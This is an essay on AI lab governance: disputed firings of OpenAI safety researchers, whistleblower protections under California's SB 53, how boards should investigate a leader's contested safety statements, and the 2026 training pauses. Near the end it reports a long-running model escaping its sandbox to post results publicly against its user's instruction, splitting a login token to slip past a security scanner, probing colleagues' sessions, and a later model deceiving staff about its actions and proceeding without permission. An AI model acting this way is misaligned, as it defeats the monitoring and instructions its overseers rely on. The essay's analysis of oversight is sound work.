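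OpenAI said in a public statement, reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the decision to fire them had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It also referred to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" the three had published. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports the company's claim that each had broken its policies more than once, in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI told the Journal that it had not approved Signal for such messages, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said it had no problem with Wang's access to the mailbox itself.

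The three addressed their letter, published on 8 October, to the board's Safety and Security Committee, according to The Indian Express. They asked OpenAI to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, to support open discussion with outside safety researchers, and to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators. In a passage quoted by thezvi, they asked for clear rules on working with outside organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports their claim that they had coordinated with board members and senior executives about their outside contacts. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations.

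Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has not disclosed what information the three mishandled, and nobody can now read the messages that disappeared. OpenAI may have evidence that privacy or employment law discourages it from publishing. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, notes that the company did not link the dismissals to METR or to Hugging Face, which contradicts what Korbak says it told him. OpenAI promised to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, and Wang describes such a mistake, so either OpenAI broke its promise or her account leaves something out.

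The explanations could also both be partly true. The three might have broken a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in less troublesome employees.

Twenty House Democrats took up the case on 29 October, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They asked Altman to tell them by 13 November what the researchers had shared and with whom, whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns, and whether he would promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. They also complained that OpenAI's August reply to an earlier letter had left out the two employees' warnings about monitoring. There is no public sign of a reply, a lawsuit by the three, or a finding by the Safety and Security Committee. The committee could settle much of the dispute by having someone independent examine the evidence and by publishing a conclusion,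 even one of two sentences.

The researchers worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but METR was among the evaluators OpenAI signed agreements with in November.

They also feared that colleagues would stop speaking up. Korbak says they are hearing from former colleagues who are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. Such fear can make a company much less likely to learn of a problem. If eight people see the same warning sign and each has a 30 per cent chance of reporting it, the company has a 94 per cent chance of hearing about it. If fear cuts each person's chance to 5 per cent, the company's chance falls to 34 per cent. People who work together influence one another, so the real fall could be steeper.

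### What staff may tell an external evaluator

OpenAI has good reasons to protect its designs. A rival that learned how Astra works could save months of research, and Balesni wanted to prevent a race to copy a model that people can't monitor. Disappearing messages leave an honest employee unable to prove what they sent. Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. That is a fair defence of using them with friends, but a weaker defence of using them for work with an evaluator.

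A danger that staff need to report can also be a trade secret. A design that hides a model's reasoning is commercially valuable, and it is also what an evaluator most needs to know about. Anthropic has the same problem, since it keeps model architecture from METR. An employee there who was worried about a new design would also need to know what they were allowed to disclose.

A company can draw much of that line before anyone has to guess. The rules might look like this.

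| Information | What an employee may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents, logs, approvals and the employee's own opinion | Tell the evaluator at any time, without informing a manager | "The requests went to six addresses" |
| The effect of a secret design | Tell the evaluator at any time | "We can read about half as much of the model's reasoning as before" |
| The secret design itself | Ask an internal reviewer, who answers within two working days; a refusal goes to the safety committee | How the model reasons without writing its steps down |
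| Customer data, passwords and legal advice | Withhold it, but tell the evaluator that it exists | A lawyer's memo on the March restart |

Distinguishing a design from its effects would have covered much of what the OpenAI researchers wanted to discuss. This won't always work, because an expert can sometimes infer the design from its effects. The company accepts some of that risk when it admits an evaluator, and it can bind the evaluator to secrecy.

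The rules should also name the evaluator's staff and the capacity in which each is acting. Greenblatt worked for Redwood, helped METR with the investigation as a contractor, and campaigned in public for policies that OpenAI's researchers were debating. An employee could easily have permission to talk to him in one of these roles but not another. The company should provide a messaging system that keeps every message and that project managers can't read. It can then reasonably forbid other apps for this work. Someone who uses the wrong app once should be corrected, unless they did it to hide something.

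OpenAI's agreement with Apollo already draws a clear line, but its limits on contact with staff would discourage the imagined engineer from speaking.

### What California's law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, gives stronger protection to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

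A covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. The developer may not punish an employee for such a report, or use a contract or policy to prevent it.

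A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. That is a high bar for an engineer whose only evidence is one odd log. Proving a breach of the act may be easier, because large developers must follow their own published safety frameworks and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it is doubtful that these duties cover what a lead tells the company's own directors, and they may not cover a promise that appears only in OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework.

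Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who files one. They must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, but an officer or director accused in a report doesn't receive that report. This exception is valuable when the accused is the lead. A quarter is too long to wait during a training run, so a company needs a faster route for urgent concerns.

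If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This standard suits cases where a company had both a legitimate and a retaliatory reason for the dismissal.

The act doesn't cover contractors, or employees of a partner such as Irregular, which built the environments for Anthropic's tests. Most of the 200 engineers who received the imagined model in April probably aren't covered either, since using a model doesn't make someone responsible for its risks. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a suspected breach of the law to the authorities, but it is little help to those who report a danger that doesn't involve a breach.

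The act also doesn't list outside evaluators or journalists among the protected recipients. Korbak and Balesni may well have been covered employees, while Wang's coverage would depend on her duties. If they sued under the act, the concerns they had raised with managers would help them more than their messages to METR, but only if those concerns met the act's high threshold.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with senators from both parties in May 2025, would go further. It would protect contractors as well as employees, and cover reports of security lapses and of a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if no one had broken the law. A dismissed worker could complain to the Department of Labor and later go to court. The bill appears not to have become law, since in late October 2026 the House Democrats were still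 asking Altman for a voluntary promise.

### What the companies have published

OpenAI's record explains some of the distrust. In 2024 the public learned that the company had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned that April, said he gave up his equity to stay free to criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it would not enforce the agreements and released former staff from them.

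Anonymous whistleblowers then complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, as Whistleblowers Blog's *Following Whistleblower Disclosure Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* recounts. The senators asked whether OpenAI's employee agreements had discouraged reports to regulators. Their *Letter to OpenAI*, from Senator Schatz's office, pointed out that the company required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers and asked whether it did the same itself. Senator Grassley demanded documents that August, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024).

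OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. The policy bans retaliation, offers an anonymous hotline and confirms that staff may go to government agencies. The Preparedness Framework directs employees to this policy if they think the company has broken the framework.

In version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, Anthropic let staff anonymously report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and promised a route to the board for reports about that officer. It also promised that no agreement would stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. The officer was an odd choice to receive reports, because the officer and the chief executive made the final decisions under the policy. A report that the chief executive had misjudged a risk could therefore go to the person who had agreed with that judgment.

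Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets out no reporting channel. DeepMind staff can use Google's general code of conduct, which bans retaliation and offers a helpline for any misconduct. Such a helpline may handle reports of bribery well, but the person answering it also has to know whom to call about a model probing a server at night.

Anthropic's published process for reporting concerns suits containment best because it covers breaches of the safety policy and lets staff bypass the officer in charge. None of the three companies appears to have published a deadline for answering urgent concerns or a count of the concerns it receives. Companies could easily publish a count without identifying anyone, and directors of a company with several thousand staff should be worried if it receives no reports in a year.

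### Telling a leak from a report

Companies and employees often describe the same act differently. OpenAI reportedly dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He says he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board. A board needs to judge such disputes without relying on the accuser's choice of words.

To tell a report from a leak, the board should first ask who received the information. A director, a regulator or an evaluator bound to secrecy can act on a warning without giving the secret to a competitor. Next, the board should compare what the employee disclosed with what the recipient needed. An engineer who sends an evaluator the logs of one stopped run is making a report. If the engineer also sends the unrelated design of the next model, that part is a leak. Telling a journalist is harder to judge. It may be defensible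 if the danger is serious and the internal channels have failed, but it exposes the information most widely and the employee can't take it back.

The board should also find out how the company treated others who broke the same rule. Suppose 60 employees used an unapproved app for work, 12 of them were outspoken critics of the company, and the company dismissed three people, all of them critics. If it had chosen the three at random, the chance of that result would be about 0.6 per cent. Companies don't choose at random, and the three may have done something worse than the other 57, but the board should ask what that was and see the evidence.

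Whoever gathers that evidence shouldn't report to an executive the employee has criticised. The employee should get the specific allegation in writing and a chance to answer it before the company decides. If the company has to keep some details secret from the employee, the investigator can still show them to the safety committee. This process delays an employer with a strong case by a few days, but it produces a record the employer can defend to the rest of its staff.

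## Investigating a lead whose account is disputed

A lead whom colleagues accuse of lying deserves the same fair process as an employee whom the company accuses of leaking. But the lead often controls the accusers' promotions, can access the records and may have a say in who investigates. The procedure therefore has to protect the lead from false accusations and also keep the lead from interfering with the inquiry.

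In May 2026, jurors in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI watched a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), she testified that Sam Altman once told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed models before release. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no".

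### The steps, and how much proof each needs

Someone the lead can't instruct, such as the head of internal review or the chair of the board's safety committee, should run the first steps. The deadlines below suit a company whose models are still running.

| Step | Deadline | Proof needed |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the exact statement and the conflicting evidence | Same day | A conflict that someone can point to |
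| Preserve the records | Same day, before the lead hears of the inquiry | The same |
| Ask the second person named in the statement | One day | The same |
| Move pending containment decisions to someone else | As soon as the answers conflict | A credible doubt, even if the lead is probably right |
| Appoint investigators the lead did not choose | One week | A conflict that the first answers don't explain |
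| Let the lead answer | At least five working days to prepare | None; every accused lead gets this |
| Report the findings in writing | 30 days | For a false statement, more likely than not; for a deliberate lie, clear and convincing evidence |
| Decide what to publish | Two weeks after the report | The same as for the finding itself |

"Clear and convincing" is an American standard of proof that requires a claim to be highly probable. A board should also apply it before dismissing a lead for deception, although the law doesn't usually require this. Directors can generally dismiss a chief executive simply for losing their confidence.

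How much proof the board needs before taking a decision away from a lead depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose that taking it away from an honest lead causes a two-day delay, and that leaving it with a dishonest one risks 20 times as much harm as that delay. If *p* is the chance that the lead's account is false, the board should take the decision away whenever 20*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* is above about 5 per cent.

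If dismissing an honest lead and keeping a dishonest one would do equal harm, the board should dismiss the lead only if it thinks dishonesty is more than 50 per cent likely. Once the board has given the containment decisions to someone else, keeping a dishonest lead for a few more weeks might do only a third as much harm as dismissing an honest one, and the threshold rises to 75 per cent. Moving those decisions early, on weak evidence, therefore gives the board time to wait for strong evidence before a dismissal it can't undo.

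### Checking what Altman told Murati

The allegation "Altman misled people about safety" is too vague to investigate. A much better version is "Altman told Murati that the legal department had decided this model did not need to go to the safety board", which specifies the decision, the model and who would have made the decision. An investigator would add the date and the words Altman used, as far as anyone has them.

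Next, the company should copy all relevant messages, approvals and minutes, including those that might help the lead, and switch off automatic deletion. An accuser's own file isn't enough. The OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever gave the board about 70 pages on Altman's conduct, drawn from Slack messages and personnel documents, according to the *New Yorker* investigation described in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* (2026). Even if every page was genuine, he had chosen them to make a case, so investigators would also need the messages he left out.

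Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) quotes Murati's testimony that she then checked Altman's account with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that what the two men said was "not the same thing". She sent the model to the safety board.

Murati's check showed that Altman's and Kwon's accounts conflicted, but not why. Kwon might have given Altman a cautious answer that Altman took as permission, or Kwon might have changed his mind. Altman might also have invented the clearance. Any messages between the two men from before Murati asked would help show which happened.

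A second person's denial of a lead's statement is usually stronger evidence than their agreement, because many of the people a lead cites also work for the lead and may back a false statement out of fear or loyalty. Suppose, using invented figures, that the second person mistakenly contradicts a true statement 5 per cent of the time and contradicts a false one 60 per cent of the time. A contradiction is then 12 times as likely if the statement is false, whereas a confirmation is only about 2.4 times as likely if it is true. This pattern is a reason to ask the witness an open question, such as "What did you tell Sam about this model?", and to get the reply in writing before the lead can discuss it with them.

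When Murati sent the model to the safety board, she also gave the board the pending decision. She didn't have to prove that Altman had lied, and if he had been right, the company would have lost only the time the review took. But Murati was the chief technology officer, and an engineer who found the same conflict might not have had the power to send the model to the board. The written rules should therefore transfer the decision automatically.

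### The other disputed statements of 2022 and 2023

Several other accounts concern what Altman told OpenAI's directors about safety. Ronan Farrow, one of the *New Yorker* reporters, wrote that Altman assured the board in late 2022 that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the documents and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features. If the report is right, Toner discovered this because she asked for the documents instead of asking Altman whether he was sure.

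Another account concerns a test of GPT-4 in India. Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's safety staff, testified that Microsoft had released a version of the model there through its Bing search engine before the safety board evaluated it. According to AIChief's *Musk's lawsuit puts OpenAI's safety to the test*, she thought the model posed no significant risk but wanted the company "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". The *New Yorker* reported that Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about the release from an employee, not Altman. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the release among the red flags that led the board to dismiss him.

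Microsoft made that release, so it is evidence against Altman only if he knew the review was missing and kept this from the directors. A board that doesn't check this can end up blaming a lead for a partner's mistake.

McCauley was also central to a dispute unrelated to models. According to Transformer, Altman reportedly led one director to believe, falsely, that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. The directors could check this by asking McCauley, just as Murati checked with Kwon.

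Witnesses repeated some of these claims under oath, while others rest on press reports. The table separates them.

| Claim | Status | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman told Murati that the legal department had exempted a model from review | Sworn by Murati | Messages between Altman, Kwon and Murati |
| Altman told the board that a safety panel had approved certain features | Reported by the *New Yorker* | Board minutes and the panel's approvals |
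| Microsoft released GPT-4 in India before the safety review | Sworn by Campbell | The date Altman learned of it, and his briefings to the board |
| Altman led a director to believe that McCauley wanted Toner removed | Reported | Separate statements from McCauley and the director |
| The board did not know in advance about ChatGPT's launch | Sworn by Toner and by Shivon Zilis, another former director | Notes showing who decided whom to tell |
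| Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying" | Sutskever confirmed under oath that he had written this in 2023; Altman disputes that he is dishonest | A check of each example in the memo |

The claim of a pattern of dishonesty needs the most care. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI CEO's integrity challenged in US trial over charitable breach claims*, reports that one witness described "a toxic culture of lying" at the company. Five accounts of dishonesty are strong evidence if five people saw separate events, but much weaker if all five heard the same story from one colleague. In *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report Toner's testimony that Sutskever's approach to her was a starting point for Altman's dismissal. An investigator would therefore want to know which examples of dishonesty she saw herself and which she heard about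 from him.

### Altman's answer and Murati's support

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, began cross-examining Altman in court on 12 May by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy. Altman replied, "I believe so." Molo then asked whether business associates had called Altman deceptive and a liar. "I have heard people say that," he answered, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

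Asking Altman whether he believed himself trustworthy may have been effective in front of a jury, but it is a poor way to investigate, because an honest man and a practised liar would both say yes. An investigator would learn more by asking him what Kwon told him about the model, when, and whether either of them wrote it down. Altman should see the allegation and the relevant records before he answers, because otherwise the interview mostly tests his memory of a conversation from years ago.

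Some of Murati's testimony also favours Altman. She said her issue with him wasn't about safety and that "it is about Sam creating chaos", according to the Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. She complained that he told one person one thing and another person something completely different. A reader could fairly conclude that she saw him as a disorganised manager who avoided conflict, rather than someone determined to get dangerous models past reviewers.

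That bears on Altman's motive, but it doesn't make the statement about the legal department true or harmless. A chief executive who tells people what they want to hear may tell an impatient product team that a review is unnecessary, and the model then goes unreviewed, whatever the reason. The board therefore needs separate findings on whether the statement was false and why he made it.

Murati also worked for Altman's return after the board dismissed him, because she thought OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart". 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) reports that she repeated this at a Bloomberg conference in June 2026. Toner has described her less kindly, as someone who was waiting to see which side would win without realising that her own choice would decide it. Sutskever says he backed Altman's return for a similar reason to Murati's, to keep the company from being destroyed.

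They both supported Altman because of what they thought his removal would do to the company, and neither withdrew their factual claims by doing so. In Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’*, Murati also faults the directors for not following a trustworthy process. She could consistently believe that Altman had misled her, that the board had handled his dismissal badly and that OpenAI would collapse without him.

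The trial did not decide whether Altman had told the truth. On 18 May a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk said that the court had decided only "a calendar technicality" and that he would appeal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. A verdict on the merits might not have helped much either, because the claims were about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and what Altman said to Murati was only evidence about his character.

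### The WilmerHale review

OpenAI had a much better chance to settle the facts two years earlier. After Altman returned in November 2023, the board appointed directors Bret Taylor and Larry Summers to oversee a review of his dismissal. They interviewed several law firms and chose two lawyers from WilmerHale, according to an update from Taylor that OpenAI posted (2023). The lawyers finished in March 2024. They had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI mess resolved* (2024).

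The review was substantial, and Altman did not formally choose the people who conducted it. But Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the agreement that brought him back. If the review had found him unfit to lead, that would have meant their board had begun with a serious mistake. A retired judge who had no part in the November decision would have been a better choice to oversee the review.

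According to OpenAI's published summary, WilmerHale found that the earlier board had acted within its broad discretion when it dismissed Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the board had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without letting him address its concerns, and that the dismissal stemmed from a breakdown of trust and not from worries about product safety or security.

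The finding means that the directors were allowed to dismiss Altman but not obliged to, so it doesn't clear him, though his supporters could read it that way. Many kinds of conduct can permit dismissal without requiring it, including making several false statements to colleagues. The summary doesn't settle whether Altman misdescribed the legal department's view or show whether WilmerHale examined the question.

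The criticism of the earlier board's process is well founded. If the directors had spent a few hours going through the documents with Altman, they might have cleared up an honest misunderstanding or gotten an answer they could prove was false. Because they skipped this step, they gave his supporters a fair complaint and lacked evidence they would soon need.

The review also had a weakness in how it gathered evidence. Transformer cites a *Washington Post* report that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators relevant information. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 staff had signed a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft, so anyone who wanted to speak against him would have belonged to a small minority, and he was again their chief executive. Thousands of documents can't fully replace testimony from such employees, because they know which documents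 matter.

A law firm can fix this cheaply by taking calls and messages directly from staff, keeping their names from the company, and asking the board to promise in writing that nobody will try to identify them. The firm should then look for independent evidence for whatever the staff report, since an anonymous accuser can also lie.

Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire* summarises the *New Yorker*'s finding that no written report of WilmerHale's inquiry came out, and that six people involved thought the inquiry seemed designed to limit transparency. Those six may have had their own grievances. OpenAI could have answered them by publishing the questions it gave WilmerHale and the firm's answer to each. Toner and McCauley responded to the outcome by stating that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

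### What a clean record is worth

A lead under investigation will often point out that nothing has gone wrong. No one has shown that the release in India harmed anybody, and the model that Altman wanted to exempt might have passed its review easily. Investigators need to know how much weight to give such a record, and they can use the case of the space shuttle *Challenger* to calculate it.

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, wrote in an appendix to its report that engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle and its crew near 1 in 100 for each flight, while NASA management put it near 1 in 100,000. If management had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

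Before the accident, shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss. If the engineers were right, the chance of such a record was 0.99²⁴, or about 79 per cent. If management was right, it was 0.99999²⁴, or about 99.98 per cent. The ratio of these chances is only about 1.3 to 1 in favour of management's estimate, even though the engineers' estimate of the risk was a thousand times greater.

The 25th flight ended in a loss. A loss on any one flight was 1,000 times as likely under the engineers' estimate as under the other one (0.01 divided by 0.00001). Counting the 24 earlier successes as well, the record favoured the engineers' estimate by nearly 800 to 1.

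NASA would have needed 299 flights in a row without a loss for its record to favour management's figure by even 20 to 1. It flew its shuttles only 135 times in 30 years, and lost two of them. The calculation assumes that every flight carried the same risk, which isn't quite true, but no reasonable correction would make 24 flights good evidence for a risk of 1 in 100,000.

If 24 models skip a safety review and none causes harm, a one-in-100 risk of disaster remains almost as plausible as a negligible one. Likewise, checking 24 of a lead's statements and finding them all true rules out constant lying, but it does little to rule out that the lead misleads people one time in a hundred, when a launch depends on it.

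Near misses are far more informative. On earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Managers were reassured that the seals had held, but Feynman argued that the damage was a sign of something wrong, because the designers hadn't expected any. The imagined model's probe of an outside server in March is a similar sign, even if it didn't harm the server. Investigators should therefore count missed reviews and unexplained alerts as well as accidents.

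They can also ask people to write down their answers separately before discussing them, as Feynman did. He later recalled asking a group of engineers and their manager for the chance that the shuttle's main engine would fail. The engineers answered around 1 in 200 or 1 in 300. The manager first wrote that he couldn't quantify it and, when Feynman pressed him, gave 1 in 100,000. If they had discussed the question first, the engineers might have deferred to their boss and Feynman might never have noticed the gap.

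### Writing and publishing the findings

Investigators should put their findings in writing, even when the company's lawyers would prefer a spoken briefing. Directors who are only briefed aloud can later remember the findings differently, and their successors will have no record to consult. The report should assess each of the lead's statements separately, because a general verdict such as "we retain full confidence" can hide a false statement among several true ones.

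The dispute at the imagined company is about how the lead explained the March alert to the directors in April. The on-call engineer contradicted that explanation. The findings might look like this.

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| What did the lead tell the committee? | "The engineers repeated the download and saw similar requests." |
| Was it accurate? | No. The repeated download contacted one address, and the model had contacted six. |
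| How do the investigators know? | They ran the download again. They also questioned both engineers separately. |
| Did the lead know? | Probably. Records show that the lead opened the on-call engineer's note about the six addresses on 12 March. The evidence is short of clear and convincing. |
| The lead's answer | "I opened it on my phone between meetings and missed the point about the addresses." |
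| What the investigators could not check | The first six hours of logs, which the system overwrote |
| Recommendation | A second reviewer decides all restarts for this model until the cause is clear. The evidence does not support dismissal for deception. |

The board's restriction rests on the investigators' finding that the lead's statement was false. The lead may still find the restriction unfair, since the board hasn't proved that they lied. But whoever was at fault, the directors made decisions about a dangerous system based on that false statement.

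The board then has to decide who else should see the report. Regulators and outside evaluators should get any part that affects a safety claim the company has made to them. The public should at least learn what the investigators examined, who appointed them, what they concluded about each public claim and what they couldn't establish. The company can leave out security details and the names of junior witnesses. It should print the lead's answer in full.

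The case for publishing the report is just as strong if it clears the lead. A short, specific finding that Kwon had given Altman the advice he described would have protected Altman better than the board's statement of full confidence in him.

### When a false safety statement breaks the law

A company that repeats a lead's false claim in public may also be breaking the law. California's SB 53 bans AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. It also bans large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, from making such statements about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks.

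The act makes an exception for a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If the imagined lead sincerely tells the public that monitors cover all the company's work, but never asked the team that runs the monitors, the statement may be in good faith without being reasonable. Once the company has learned from its own investigation that some work goes unmonitored, it can hardly repeat the claim in good faith.

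This could tempt a board to avoid written findings. Directors who do so take a risk of their own, because a court may ask why they chose not to find out whether a warning was true.

The penalties are modest. A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 26 minutes. The penalty falls on the company, not the lead who misled it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows up to $3 million for repeat violations.

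SB 53 would probably not have covered the conversation Murati described, which took place years before the act and involved a private remark about a legal opinion. The ban would be much more likely to apply if OpenAI today told the public that every model had passed its safety review when one had not.

Statements that are accurate but incomplete will be harder to judge. For example, Anthropic publicly claimed in August that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, but left out its private doubts. A prosecutor could call that misleading. Anthropic could reply that publishing a central estimate is reasonable, and it would have a decent chance of winning.

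No one is publicly known to have paid a penalty under the ban. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the act by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied the accusation, which mainly concerned the separate duty to follow a published framework. It is unclear whether California's November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on the ban, since the allegation of 80 loss-of-control incidents is about how the company ran its models.

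Securities law may be a stronger deterrent once AI companies list their shares. It forbids materially false statements to investors, who can sue for their losses, and both the company and the executive who made the statement can be liable. Investors would have to show that the executive knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, so the case could depend on the messages and approvals the company preserved on the first day of its inquiry.

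## Pausing the work or removing the lead

The imagined company's investigators recommended that a second reviewer decide every restart. They didn't recommend dismissing the lead or stopping the project. Boards need intermediate options like this, because a board that can only dismiss the chief executive will tolerate a lot before doing so. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about an early version of that document, welcomed a promise that OpenAI's board could overrule leadership. It noted that frontier developers rarely gave their boards any specific power besides removing the chief executive.

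### Six remedies

The table runs from the mildest remedy to the strongest. "Committee" again means the board's safety committee.

| Remedy | Who can order it | How others verify it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra reporting | The committee's chair | An internal reviewer compares each report with the logs | After three months of accurate reports |
| Second signature | The committee | The system refuses a restart that lacks either approval | The committee votes after auditing the decisions |
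| Transfer of containment decisions | The chair for one week, then the committee | The lead's account can no longer change containment settings | The committee decides once investigators report |
| Pause | Anyone close to the system for one run; the head of security or the committee for a whole model | An outside evaluator compares the list of running jobs with the computing power in use | Someone independent of the project confirms that the work has passed a written test |
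| Suspension of the lead | The full board | The company's systems reject the lead's credentials, and a deputy has taken over | After 30 days, unless the board extends it |
| Removal of the lead | The full board | The successor holds every approval the lead held | It is permanent |

If the lead works under a chief executive, the chief executive should also be able to order any of these, but not to cancel one that the committee has ordered.

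A board may need to pause the work and dismiss the lead at the same time. Dismissing a dishonest lead doesn't stop a training run that is already under way, and the dishonesty remains a problem if the board only pauses the work. A pause is much easier to undo than a dismissal, so a board can order one on weaker evidence.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work during 2026, but neither let an outsider decide when to start again, as far as the public record shows.

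| What stopped | Restart condition | Who judged that the company had met it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal use of a long-running model | New safeguards catch the earlier misbehaviour | OpenAI | Limited use resumed before 20 July |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Stricter alignment, security and monitoring standards | OpenAI | Resumed after two weeks |
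| OpenAI: its largest training run | More evidence of alignment, and new security requirements | OpenAI | Restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | Confidence in additional safeguards | OpenAI | Resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | None published | Nobody yet | Still held back in mid-November |
| Anthropic: external hacking tests and some riskier training | Unclear | Apparently Anthropic | The training pause lasted several weeks |

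The long-running model disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture in May. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what the model did while staff had limited access to it. After spending an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, it posted results on the public site GitHub, although its user had told it to post them only on Slack. In another case, it split a login token into two pieces so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it. OpenAI paused access, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately.

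To decide whether to restore access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI rated the rest low in severity. The rest included attempts to get into other employees' computing sessions without good reason, and a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop if the command hadn't timed out. Another reviewer might have rated these as more severe. OpenAI didn't publish a pass mark, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have accepted a worse result.

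In August, after the Hugging Face attack, Sam Altman announced a broader pause himself. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, he wrote that the company had always said it would act if it felt capabilities were outstripping safety work. OpenAI hasn't said whether he made the decision alone or with the board's safety committee. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and tests continued while the largest planned runs stayed on hold.

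The pause also stopped some safety research, because that research needs the same computers. OpenAI sensibly responded by moving safety and alignment work into the new, more secure environments first.

OpenAI's explanation of the restart doesn't quite match the condition it had set. On 18 August it wrote that the largest run would wait for tests of its safeguards and more evidence of alignment. On 1 September it wrote that the run had restarted "after the new safety and security requirements were put in place". Putting requirements in place is easier than showing that a model is aligned. OpenAI did publish some evidence of alignment in the same post. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving their task, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. But the restarted run was for future versions of Astra, which could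 behave differently.

GPT-6.1 Astra behaved differently, although it's unclear whether it came from that run. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to go ahead without permission. OpenAI cancelled the planned release in late September. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the interview in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (thezvi), praised the company for being open about it. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base model. Cancelling the release protected customers, but it didn't by itself determine what OpenAI's own staff could do with the model.

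### How the September pause ended

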